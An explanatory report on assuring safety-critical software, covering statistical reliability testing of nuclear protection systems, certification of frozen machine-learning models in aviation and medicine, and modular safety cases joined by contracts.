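The worst case shows why the tests are added. Suppose parts 1 and 2 contain the same fault and fail on exactly the same fraction *q* of demands, while part 3 is perfect. Each test of either part is a chance to expose the fault, so the probability that both parts pass all their tests is (1 − q)^(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tests. This is the earlier formula with n₁ + n₂ in place of *N*. Tests of part 3 can't expose the fault, so they don't count. Bishop and Povyakalo prove that no other pattern of failures consistent with the tests can give the system a pfd above this bound.

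This is why they don't have to assume that the parts fail independently. Two parts that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent, and once in 1,000 if their failures coincided completely. The bound already allows for complete coincidence, so any weaker connection between the failures can only make the system better than the bound. The disadvantage is that a design gets no credit for having parts that fail on different demands.

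The arrangement of the parts has a large effect on the number of tests. These are the figures for three parts and the same target of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence:

| Arrangement | The system fails if | Tests on each part | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one part can trip the reactor | All three fail | 1,535 | 4,605 |
| Two votes needed, identical software | All three fail, as they always do together | 1,535 | 4,605 |
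| Two votes needed, different software | Any two fail | 2,303 | 6,909 |
| Chain in which every part must work | Any one fails | 4,605 | 13,815 |

Three different programs need more tests than three identical ones, because a test of one identical program is a test of all three. If the programs differ, a fault could affect two of them and leave the third sound, and tests of the third would not reveal it. This result is about what the tests can prove and does not show which system is safer.

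Splitting tests unevenly among programs can waste most of a test programme. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, testers split 3,000 tests among three different programs. With 1,000 tests on each, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.0015. With 100 on each of the first two and 2,800 on the third, it rises to 0.015, because the least-tested pair has only 200 tests in total.

The chain in the last row is the least favourable arrangement, but its combined bound is still 1 in 1,000, the same as the bound for each of its three parts. Adding the three bounds to get 3 in 1,000 would be overcautious. For all three parts to be as bad as their bounds allow, each would have had to pass a run of tests that it had only a 1% chance of passing, and the probability of all three doing so is one in a million.

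The method replaces the assumption of independent failures, but it still relies on other assumptions, particularly about the demands each part receives. Each part's tests must match the demands it will meet in the working system. This is fairly simple for three parts that monitor the same plant. In a chain, however, the second part's inputs are the first part's outputs, so replacing the first part may change the mix of tasks the second receives. The second part's old test results may then no longer apply, even though the part itself has not changed.

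The demands used for different parts also have to be separate random samples. If testers replayed the same 2,303 demands on parts 1 and 2, the second run would miss any shared fault that the first run missed. Those 4,606 test runs would count as only 2,303, and the bound would double to 2 in 1,000.

The calculation also depends on a correct list of cut sets. A fault in the voting equipment, or an interaction between parts that nobody included in the model, could defeat the system even if every part passed every test. Each part needs its own oracle, which can be harder to build than one for the whole system. Testers can easily recognise a trip, but they may have to calculate the correct value of an intermediate signal. Hardware breakdowns need a separate analysis.

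### Hinkley Point C

EDF is building two reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. Most of the public information about their statistical testing describes plans. EDF and AREVA, the French companies behind the design, proposed 5,000 tests on real protection equipment and suggested a research project to investigate running 50,000 on a simulator. ONR, the regulator, replied in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it still expected 50,000 tests.

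The basic formula explains the disagreement. At 99% confidence, 5,000 failure-free tests support a pfd of about 1 in 1,000, as at Sizewell B. About 46,000 are needed to support 1 in 10,000, the best figure that ONR accepts for a computer-based system. The obstacle to running that many is time. If each test took ten minutes, 5,000 would take about five weeks of continuous running and 50,000 almost a year.

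In 2011, EDF and AREVA planned to test one real division of the protection system (one of its four redundant sets of equipment) while a computer simulated the other three. Simulating all the hardware would allow many tests to run at once. A university submission to REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of research, describes work by May and Chen on estimating reliability in this way. But evidence from a full simulation would depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduced the real equipment, which testers would also have to establish.

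The companies also expected to develop a qualitative argument for running fewer statistical tests on later versions of the software. This would be an important concession, because the formula does not count tests of a previous version. To justify counting any of them, the engineers would have to argue that a change left most of the program's behaviour unchanged.

EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report submitted before construction, estimates that a full analysis of the software in a less critical automation system would take many tens of person-years. The companies considered this out of proportion to a claim of 1 in 100, so they planned a limited review of the code and 500 tests based on realistic plant events. By the formula, 461 tests without a failure would be enough for that claim at 99% confidence.

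Atkins (2020) announced a separate, independent analysis of the main protection software's code using MALPAS, which it called the largest formal proof yet attempted with the tool. The company said the work was necessary before the operator could load fuel.

ONR's *Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021) reports that the project had downgraded the supplier's factory tests of version 1 to "debugging" and based no safety claim for the application software on them. The inspector found unsigned test procedures and incomplete records, and asked for improvements because the results would still influence the next version. By March 2024 the supplier, Framatome, was testing version 2, effectively the version for delivery, in Erlangen, Germany. ONR (2024) found the arrangements adequate and asked only for minor improvements.

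These were functional tests, which compare the system's behaviour with its specification. They belong to the production leg and don't by themselves give a pfd. Bishop and Povyakalo wrote in 2020 that reliability testing was under way for new British stations, but neither they nor ONR's inspection summaries report how many statistical tests have been completed at Hinkley Point C, or any resulting bound. The 5,000 tests at Sizewell B are therefore the stronger precedent.

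Hinkley Point C will not depend on that bound alone. During its review of the design, ONR had significant concerns about the overall arrangement of the control systems. EDF and AREVA responded by claiming less reliability for the computers and adding a backup safety system that doesn't use them. The backup needs testing too, since its supplier is building it on a new platform designed for this plant. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2024) describes a trial round of tests in September 2024, before the final version's acceptance tests. The inspector accepted the arrangements but found a problem with the tool that generated checksums, the codes engineers use to trace test scenarios and reports.

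## How regulators extend the fixed-system approach to machine learning

Suppose a small aeroplane has a camera and software that warns the pilot about other aircraft, and one requirement is to detect a glider two kilometres ahead in daylight. In a conventional program, engineers could trace that requirement to particular lines of code and check them. A neural network instead uses millions of parameters, numbers that a training program adjusts until the network does well on example images. No single parameter represents a glider, and nobody chose the values for a reason a reviewer could check.

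*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on their planned guidance for machine learning, identifies the gap in current certification: the machine produces the detailed design, and engineers can't trace it directly to what the system is supposed to do. They can still derive requirements for the whole network from the aircraft's hazards, and the code that runs the network is ordinary code. But that code mostly repeats multiplications and additions, with few decisions, so a handful of images could satisfy the Level A coverage rules even if the network can't tell a glider from a cloud.

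Aviation regulators still require a fixed system but have changed the evidence they ask for. The developer stops all learning before approval and states the model's operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which it may operate. Evidence about the data, the training and the results, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls "learning assurance", makes up for the missing trace. After approval, the operator monitors the model in service, and each change needs a new assessment. The main challenge, according to an EASA paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), is to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data it has never seen.

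### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA's 2024 guidance for machine learning uses a W, because developers verify the model once after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer.

Developers begin with requirements for the "machine-learning constituent", which is the model plus the processing that prepares its data. For the traffic detector, the requirements might set a detection distance, a maximum rate of missed aircraft and a maximum rate of false alarms. The developers also define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the constituent is designed for, such as daylight, at least five kilometres of visibility and altitudes below 10,000 feet. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework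 for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA offers only limited guidance on this step, particularly on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the constituent and then into a network. A mistake in this step would affect all the later evidence.

The domain determines what data to collect. If the detector may operate over snow, the developers need images of aircraft over snow. They check that the data cover the whole domain and represent the conditions in realistic proportions. People label the aircraft in each image, and the developers divide the images into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set that they keep back until the end. The sets have to be independent, because if frames from one encounter with a glider are in both the training and test sets, the network can pass by recognising near copies of its training images.

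Next, the developers choose the type of network, the measure of error that training should reduce and the rule for stopping. They record these choices so that others can examine or repeat the process, then train the model and run it on the test set.

A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how much a test score can support. If the model gets a fraction *e* of *N* independent test examples wrong, then at confidence 1 − δ,

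true error rate ≤ e + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2N)

With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. A detector that missed 2% of the aircraft in the test would have a true miss rate of at most about 3.5%. But if the 10,000 examples were video frames from only 100 encounters, they would be far from independent, and counting encounters instead of frames would widen the margin to 15 points. In either case, the bound, like the one for a reactor trip system, applies only to the mix of conditions the testers sampled.

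A miss rate of 2% per frame may be tolerable, because the same glider appears in many frames. It would be much less tolerable if every miss were of the same white glider against a white cloud. Developers therefore also look for groups of similar failures and test the model under disturbances such as blur or a dirty lens. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a machine learning model as safe if it meets set performance thresholds and its errors have been accepted. This departs from DO-178C, under which a program that sometimes fails to meet a requirement has a defect.

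After the model passes these tests, engineers may store its parameters with fewer digits so that it can run on the aircraft's smaller computer. The rounding can change a borderline detection, so they repeat the verification on the aircraft's hardware. People independent of the developers review the data and the learning process, and the engineers check the finished constituent against its original requirements.

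The evidence now links requirements to data and data to test results, without tracing requirements to the model's parameters. Much of the assurance that code reviews used to provide now has to come from the quality of the data. Methods for judging that quality are still developing. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes a research project on generalisation, representative data and robustness as central to making AI assurance practicable.

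### Two different scales of risk

EASA also classifies AI by how it divides work with people. Level 0 covers automated information gathering and analysis with no direct user and no link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person, as when the traffic detector points out a glider. Level 2 AI can act under human oversight, for example by starting a turn while the pilot supervises. Level 3 AI operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

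These levels are separate from DO-178C's Levels A to E, which depend on the worst effect of a failure. A display that tells pilots how much runway remains is only Level 1 AI, but a wrong figure could contribute to a crash if the pilots trust it. EASA warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA therefore bases the required level of assurance on safety impact as well as the AI's authority.

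The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 is to go no higher than Level C, where the worst effect of a failure is "major". The working group says this is because the technology is new. Developers can't use the standard for functions that the hazard analysis places at a higher level, such as the Level A runway-alignment function in the FAA technical centre's 2026 study. The working group also limits the first issue to supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers for training, and excludes models that learn in operation.

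### Rules still in draft

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act and sets out a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems, and leaves generative AI and several other techniques for later, according to an announcement reposted by Avionics and Testing Innovations. So it would not yet provide a route for the airline's general-purpose language model, even if the airline froze it. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them that September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

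In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its third and final planned concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 AI, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning fits awkwardly into the steps above because the model produces much of its own training data by acting, usually in a simulator. Developers therefore have to show both that the data are good and that the simulator resembles the real world.

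The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. In August 2025 the working group was aiming to publish it in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, issued in June 2026, still lists it as under development. EUROCAE also plans a report, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning.

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. The FAA was still developing its guidance in July 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, and like EASA it was adapting existing safety principles instead of replacing them. Despite their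 similar approaches, the two regulators have had difficulty harmonising their regulations, which Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes to very different rulemaking processes.

Regulators can approve a product before general rules exist by writing a special condition, an additional set of requirements for a novel feature. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has consulted on a special condition for machine learning because it found the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate. The condition draws on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's framework.

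### The traffic detector that was due in early 2026

The best-known test of this approach is PilotEye, a real system similar to the traffic detector above. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with the American avionics maker Avidyne. It uses a camera and neural networks to find aircraft that don't broadcast their position and hazards such as birds and parachutes.

Its approval date has slipped repeatedly. *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (Thurber, 2022) reported that Avidyne expected certification in 2023. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that EASA's framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). He later said that an AI-based traffic detector could receive approval early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence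 concept paper*.

Daedalean's system had probably not received approval by September 2026. Neither EASA's summary of its AI work that month nor Ryan's report from EASA's AI conference mentions an approval. When the defence company Destinus bought Daedalean in January 2026, its press release called Daedalean's technology "certified" but named no product, regulator or certificate (Destinus, 2026). Destinus also made Daedalean's former chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, head of its military programmes, so civil certification may no longer be the priority.

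The public evidence for PilotEye is mostly about how Daedalean builds it. *Daedalean PilotEye*, published in late 2025 by AOPA, the US pilots' association, reports that the system had passed two of four audits and that the third was due to begin that summer. Audits of airborne software usually cover planning first, then development, then verification, so passing two is little evidence that the detector works well enough.

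Daedalean trains the networks in its laboratories and fixes them before installation. Gouverneur told AOPA that the same input will always produce the same output. This repeatability makes testing and accident investigation easier, but it doesn't show how the network will respond to a new image, and a camera in flight almost never records exactly the same image twice. The article's conclusion that the system is always predictable is therefore too strong.

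Daedalean also reports more than 1,200 hours of flight tests for Ailumina Vista, its related system for helicopters. Even if the detector had missed nothing in that time, the formula for flight hours would rule out, with 99% confidence, only rates above one miss every 260 hours. Certification would also have to use recorded images and simulation, so the quality of the data matters even more.

The developer, Daedalean, also helped to shape the method through two joint projects with EASA on assurance for neural networks. The first produced a report in March 2020, and the second ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Regulators need this kind of help with a new technology, but Daedalean's involvement makes PilotEye a weaker test of the method than a product from a company that did not help to shape it.

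### Nuclear regulators offer principles so far

In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to manage risk according to the consequences of an AI failure and the AI's level of autonomy, and they expect a sound safety case. These principles are high-level and include no procedure for approving a trained model to trip a reactor. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) mainly covers preparing the agency to review AI when applicants propose it.

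The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has nuclear safety design requirements, SSR-2/1, that apply to any computer-based safety equipment, including AI. If designers can't show with high confidence that the equipment is reliable enough for a highly important safety function, they must provide a different means of performing that function. A plant might therefore run a trained model beside a conventional protection system, but the safety claim would have to rest mostly on the conventional system.

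Some of the methods used to assess nuclear software in Britain would be harder to apply to a trained model. For Sizewell B, analysts proved that the machine code did the same thing as the source code. A similar proof for a neural network would show that the computer multiplies and adds correctly, but not that the parameters are right. Statistical testing would be easier to apply, because it doesn't depend on how the software works inside. If a frozen model passed the same random tests as another program, the results would support the same bound on its probability of failure. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to rely mainly on non-statistical evidence, and much of that comes from examining a design that people can follow.

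Designers also have little reason to use machine learning for an ordinary reactor trip, because engineers can usually write down the rule, such as "trip above this temperature". Recognising a glider is a better use for a neural network because nobody can write an adequate rule for it, but without such a rule the network is harder to certify.

### What freezing gains, and what it costs

When a model is frozen, the evidence about it applies to the version in use. Freezing also lets a fleet's combined experience count as evidence about one model. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 1,000 hours under similar conditions without a detection failure. If they all carry the same frozen model, the 99% bound on its failure rate is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If each aircraft's model learned separately, there would be at most 1,000 hours of evidence for each model, and the bound for any one of them would be 100 times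 higher even if it had not changed during those hours. After an incident, investigators can also replay the recorded images through a frozen model and reproduce the error.

The first drawback is that developers must revisit the assurance case after every update. When programmers change a few lines of conventional code, they can trace which requirements the change could affect. Retraining, however, can alter every parameter at once. Adding pictures of drones to the training set may make the detector worse at finding gliders, and nobody can see this by comparing the old and new parameters.

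Rerunning the recorded test images takes little effort, which considerably reduces this burden. But if developers keep choosing the version that scores best on the same test set, that set gradually becomes part of the training process, and its results overstate how well the detector performs. Fresh evidence takes much more work to collect, because supporting a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence would require about 4,605 new, independent encounters without a miss for each new version. A company might reasonably put off a useful improvement because of this, leaving pilots with the weaker detector.

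A frozen model can also become outdated as its environment changes. If small drones become common near airports, for example, earlier test results will no longer reflect the conditions the model faces. EASA expects organisations to watch for falling performance and for data drift, a growing difference between the data the model receives in service and its training data. Under EASA's current proposal, organisations may use what they find to retrain the model offline and then install the new version through a documented change process.

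An assurance case does not support using a system outside its operational design domain. If the approval covers only daylight, the case gives no reason to trust the detector at night, however well it works then. Checks during operation could detect darkness and switch the detector off. Out-of-domain use is harder to detect for the language model that summarises maintenance logs, because a request to suggest a repair can arrive in the same format, from the same mechanic and about the same log as a request for a summary. The model's domain therefore has to specify the task as well as the conditions, and it is disputed whether anyone can describe such a domain completely.

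### Approving a plan of changes in advance

Since December 2022, American medical-device law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The original device must be safe and effective without any of those changes.

The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that each plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

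Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new model of scanner. The protocol could require 2,000 new scans from at least five hospitals, and set minimum rates for detecting strokes and for correctly clearing healthy patients. If a retrained version fell below either minimum, the company could not release it under the plan.

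If the acceptance test allows each version's stroke detection rate to be one percentage point lower than the previous version's, ten updates could reduce the rate from 95% to 85% while each passes the test. A fixed minimum rate, or a comparison with the version the FDA first reviewed, would prevent this.

EASA's proposed approach and the FDA's both rely on controlled updates, but the FDA can approve the method for producing evidence before the evidence exists. This makes the original review more demanding, because reviewers have to judge whether the protocol would catch a bad version that nobody has built yet. The FDA's guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, so a plan could in principle cover software that changes in use, if the manufacturer can specify the changes and the tests precisely enough.

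A plan can't cover a change to the device's intended use. If the company wanted its stroke software to look for tumours, it would need a new submission, even if the retraining method stayed the same. It would generally also need one for a change the plan doesn't describe, an update that departs from the protocol, or a significant revision of the plan.

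## The case for modular arguments joined by contracts

A predetermined change control plan works when a manufacturer can describe the intended changes one by one. A shared aircraft computer allows too many possible changes to describe this way. Ten programs can be distributed over four processors in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million, not counting updates to the programs or the addition of new ones.

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, explained that developers could write a safety case covering every configuration of a shared computer, but this would be prohibitively expensive for all but the smallest systems. They could instead write a case for one configuration, but they would then need a new case after every change and would lose the flexibility that made a shared computer attractive.

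Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, proposed dividing the safety case into modules that match the structure of the system. Each program has its own module of argument, and further modules cover the hardware, the operating system and the interactions between programs. Contracts record how the modules depend on one another. When a program changes, engineers revise its module and check its contracts. If the contracts still hold, they don't have to revise the other modules.

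### What each module has to declare

Kelly's interface for a module has seven parts. His example is the top-level module for a "System X" with three safety-related functions:

| Part of the interface | In the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Claims the module supports | System X is acceptably safe |
| 2. Evidence it presents | None |
| 3. Context it defines | The list of safety-related functions |
| 4. Claims that still need support from some other module | Function C is acceptably safe |
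| 5. Claims it takes from a named module | Functions A and B are acceptably safe; all functions are independent |
| 6. Evidence it takes from a named module | None |
| 7. Context it takes from a named module | None |

Part 4 doesn't specify who will supply the missing argument, whereas part 5 names the module that contains it. Goal Structuring Notation calls a claim like part 5 an "away goal". The claim appears in one module, but its supporting argument is in another, whose name is shown at the bottom of the claim's box. Here, "all functions are independent" points to a separate independence module. The top-level argument needs this claim because three functions that are safe individually could still interfere with one another.

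Programmers usually hide a component's internal details from its users. Kelly makes an exception for evidence and context, which an argument module must declare in full, however deep in the argument they occur. Otherwise, two modules could rest on conflicting assumptions without anyone noticing. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996 after engineers reused software from Ariane 4, as an example of the harm undeclared assumptions can cause.

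### Joining two modules

Suppose the autopilot shares its computer with an air-data program that calculates pressure altitude. Pressure altitude is the height that corresponds to the outside air pressure in a standard atmosphere. The autopilot's module needs support for the claim that this altitude is accurate to within 50 feet and at most 100 milliseconds old. The air-data module supports the stronger claim that it is accurate to within 30 feet and at most 50 milliseconds old.

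Engineers first match each module's claims to the other modules' needs. The air-data claim more than meets the autopilot's need, so these two match. Engineers also check what the air-data module needs from the autopilot, which may include a guarantee that the autopilot won't overload the data bus, the shared link between the programs. Kelly allows two modules to support each other in this way, provided that no claim ends up supporting itself.

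They then check that the evidence and context agree. In one of Kelly's examples, one module assumes an operating temperature of 10–20 °C and another assumes 20–30 °C. Both arguments may be sound, but they can't both describe equipment in the same bay. Conflicts in the evidence are harder to find. A fault tree in one module might treat two sensors as independent, while a system diagram in another shows them sharing a power supply. Kelly admits that this check is much harder to carry out than to state.

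Next, the engineers follow every cross-reference to check that the cited claim, evidence or context exists in the named module. Finally, they record a contract that lists the modules involved, the claims they matched, the context and evidence they found consistent, and the cross-references they resolved. If another supplier later offers an air-data program, engineers can compare it with this contract without rereading the whole autopilot argument.

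### Rely and guarantee

Kelly compares this with rely-guarantee reasoning, a method that the computer scientist Cliff Jones developed for programs that run at the same time. A programmer proves something about each program separately, in the form "if the other programs respect condition *R*, this one will respect condition *G*". For the autopilot and the air-data program, the two proofs fit together if

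*G*(air data) implies *R*(autopilot), and *G*(autopilot) implies *R*(air data).

In a safety case module, the supported claims correspond to *G*, and everything the module needs from elsewhere corresponds to *R*.

Matching the conditions is not always enough. Suppose the autopilot promises to keep its messages short as long as the air-data program does, and the air-data program makes the same promise in return. Both could send long messages from the start without breaking their promises. To rule this out, the programmer has to show that both begin with short messages, and that each sends another short one whenever all earlier messages were short. Then neither program can be the first to send a long one.

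Safety case contracts are looser than these proofs because engineers mostly write them in ordinary language. In *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, Conmy and Bate give the example of a program that needs guaranteed secure communication and a supplier whose module offers one particular security method. Somebody has to judge whether that method is secure enough. Conmy and Bate use the contract to record the reasoning behind such near-matches.

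Engineers can make parts of a contract more exact. Bates, Bate and colleagues, in *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, describe contracts for a system that releases missiles and fuel tanks from an aircraft. They analyse the function, timing and values of each operation, then state in a contract what must be true before it starts and when it ends. Ruiz López, in *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems*, proposes a semi-formal language for making contracts more exact. Such a language can only express assumptions that someone has already identified, and Ruiz López describes identifying them as very laborious.

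### Why everything rests on partitioning

Contracts cover only intended interactions. Without partitioning, a fault in a cabin-lighting program could overwrite the autopilot's target altitude or use up the autopilot's processor time, even though the two programs exchange no data and every contract between the modules still appears to hold.

To keep programs apart, a hardware memory management unit blocks each one from memory outside its own area, and a scheduler controls when each one runs so that none can starve another of processor time. Engineers also have to consider shared timers, input and output devices, and the data bus. Kelly mentions a failed processor that "babbles", flooding a connection it is supposed to use and disrupting the other processors on it.

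A modular case saves work mainly because engineers argue for partitioning only once. With ten programs, there are 90 possible ways for one to corrupt another, since each of the ten could corrupt any of the other nine. An eleventh program adds 20 more. A general argument that no program can reach outside its partition covers all 110. Intended interactions still need an argument for each configuration, although engineers can divide the work. For example, the general argument can cover whether the bus delivers an altitude reading intact, while a separate argument about the air-data program covers whether the reading is right.

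This makes the partitioning argument unusually important, because an error in it could undermine every other module. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) calls for programs that share a processor and an operating system to be as isolated as if they ran in separate boxes, even when hardware fails or a program contains design errors. The partitioning software therefore has to meet the criticality level of the most critical program it protects. *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) adds that designers need to build in such properties from the beginning, because they are hard to retrofit.

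### What an applicant can carry to the next aircraft

Under DO-297, the maker of a shared computer publishes a usage domain, an exhaustive list of the conditions that users must meet for the computer to perform as stated. Each program's developer shows that the program meets those conditions, and the integrator shows that all the programs together do. DO-297 also has separate tasks for later changes and for reuse.

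When partitioning is strong enough, EASA lets developers verify programs on the platform separately, without retesting each one on the fully integrated system. DO-297 calls a system "composable" if adding a program doesn't invalidate any requirement already verified for the others.

The FAA has a separate route for software components such as operating systems. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) explains that an operating system could not get the FAA's usual equipment authorisation by itself, because that authorisation applies to avionics functions and the hardware that performs them. Under the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the developer claims full, partial or no credit for each DO-178B objective, and lists the assumptions behind each claim and the work left for the next user.

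After certifying a product that contains the component, the FAA can issue an acceptance letter. A later applicant may use the same component without another FAA review of its data if the component is unchanged, stays within the letter's limits and raises no new concerns. But the letter doesn't approve the component for the new aircraft. The applicant still has to confirm the developer's assumptions and finish any objective that received only partial credit. The applicant usually also has to repeat timing and memory analysis, integration tests and robustness tests on the new computer.

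The letter also stops applying as soon as anyone changes the component. The developer then has to analyse the effects of the change and get the new version accepted as part of another certification project. This process is reasonable for an operating system that changes every few years, but it would be of little use for a component retrained every month.

EASA doesn't recognise acceptance letters for software parts. It gives formal credit only through a European equipment authorisation, which can cover a platform alone or with its programs. Applicants may also reuse evidence from an earlier aircraft, and EASA may agree to reduce its reviews, but applicants remain fully responsible for showing that the evidence fits the new installation.

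### Replacing the air-data program

Kelly's worked safety case for a shared computer with two programs has 14 modules. Ideally, engineers write ten of them once for every configuration, including those on hardware, compilation, partitioning, and start-up and shut-down. The other four cover the two programs, their interactions and the specific configuration. The table applies Kelly's change scenarios to the autopilot and the air-data program, and adds a change of task:

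| Change | Modules that engineers reopen or add | Modules that can stay as they are |
|---|---|---|
| A new air-data program that meets the old contract | Air data | The other 13 |
| A new air-data program that breaks the contract | Air data, autopilot, interactions, configuration | The ten general modules |
| A third program on the computer | A new module for it; interactions, configuration | The other 12 |
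| A new way of managing memory | Partitioning, interactions and possibly all the others | Possibly none |
| The same air-data program, now used for automatic landing | A new landing module; air data, interactions, configuration, top-level argument | Mainly those on the computer itself |

Suppose the replacement program delivers altitude data up to 80 milliseconds old, while its predecessor's was at most 50. If the contract records the autopilot's actual limit of 100 milliseconds, the engineers do not need to reopen the autopilot's module. If they had copied the old program's 50 milliseconds into the contract, they would have to reopen the module unnecessarily. Kelly therefore advises authors to write down what they will accept instead of what they would like. For similar reasons, a module should require an outcome, such as protected memory, rather than a particular mechanism.

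Engineers making the change still have to test the new program, confirm that it meets the contract and check that it fits the memory and processor time available. Kelly's counts illustrate a design on paper and don't measure work saved on a real aircraft.

Now suppose the airline wants to use the air-data program for automatic landing. The program hasn't changed, and its altitude is still accurate to within 50 feet. That is good enough for cruising but not for deciding when to raise the nose just before touchdown. Real aircraft use a radio altimeter for that, which measures height above the ground. If the landing function requires a height accurate to two feet, no claim in the air-data module meets that requirement, so the engineers have to return to the hazard analysis and find another source of height.

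The modular case saves some work here, because the new task doesn't undermine the evidence that the computer runs programs correctly and keeps them apart. But the modular case can't supply the missing evidence that the component is suitable for the task.

### The Industrial Avionics Working Group's trial

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of five companies including BAE Systems and AgustaWestland, tried the method on a real project with funding from Britain's defence ministry. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes how the group wrote a modular safety case for the software in a military aircraft's mission computer. The project team wrote a conventional case in parallel, so the aircraft did not depend on the experiment.

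The companies had found that the cost of recertifying a nontrivial change depended on the size of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. They wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

The group began by listing changes that the aircraft might need over its lifetime, such as new customer requirements, bug fixes and replacements for obsolete hardware. There were too many to consider individually, so the method filters them by factors such as likelihood, size and relevance to safety. Engineers then place the module boundaries where they would best contain the selected changes. The savings therefore depend partly on foresight, because an unexpected change could affect many modules and require almost as much work as in a conventional case.

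Next, the group recorded what each software element guaranteed and what it depended on. One element's guarantee could meet another's dependency, forming a chain through the system. Many modules contained no safety claim, so the group had to join them to form the safety argument. This lets suppliers describe what their components do without knowing every hazard on the aircraft, but it leaves the hardest reasoning to the integrator.

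The trial also exposed a weakness in away goals. If the autopilot's module cites a particular claim in the air-data module, a change to the air-data argument may force an edit to the autopilot's module. The group therefore had modules cite a contract, which pointed to the supporting claim. Engineers could then update the contract without editing the autopilot's module. Kelly's tables had too little room to explain why a match was valid, so the group wrote its contracts as small arguments in Goal Structuring Notation.

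Fenn and colleagues concluded that a modular case was feasible for this kind of computer. They did not show that modularity made changes cheaper, because the process for certifying changes incrementally was still under development. They identified dependencies by hand and considered this adequate for this software, but recommended a more formal method for higher-risk systems. The trial is therefore good evidence that engineers can write a modular case for real software, but much weaker evidence that such a case delivers the savings that motivated it. Engineers are still pursuing those savings, and *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (2026) presents lower recertification costs as a benefit of modularity.

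### New combinations and new tasks

The method works best for new combinations of known parts. Suppose a computer runs ten programs and each has three approved versions. That allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, but engineers only have to assess 30 versions. The case can cover a combination that nobody has tested if every version meets the same contracts as the one it replaces, partitioning holds, and the contracts include everything that matters. Kelly adds that the combined effects of the parts need their own modules, though engineers disagree about whether such modules can capture them all.

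A contract has the form "if *R* holds, then *G* holds", so it gives no assurance when *R* is false. Authors can make *R* broader, which Kelly compares to making a power adaptor that works from 110 to 250 volts and can be used in more places than a single-voltage one. But the adaptor's maker has to qualify it over the whole range. Voltage lies on a scale, so the maker can test points along it and reason about the gaps. Kinds of task often have no such scale, so success at cruising is weak evidence of success at landing.

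In the landing example, an engineer proposed the new task, compared it with the air-data module and found the mismatch. This comparison happens only if somebody recognises that the task is new. Suppose the designers expected pilots to use pressure altitude only for staying clear of other aircraft, which works well because nearby aircraft share nearly the same error. A pilot might also use it to judge whether the aircraft will clear a mountain ridge. In very cold air, the aircraft can be hundreds of feet lower than its pressure altitude suggests, even with a perfectly accurate sensor. The air-data program would still meet its contract, and unless something checked the use in flight, nobody would learn from the safety case that the pilot was relying on a claim missing from that case.

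## The case for carrying test results over to a new task mix

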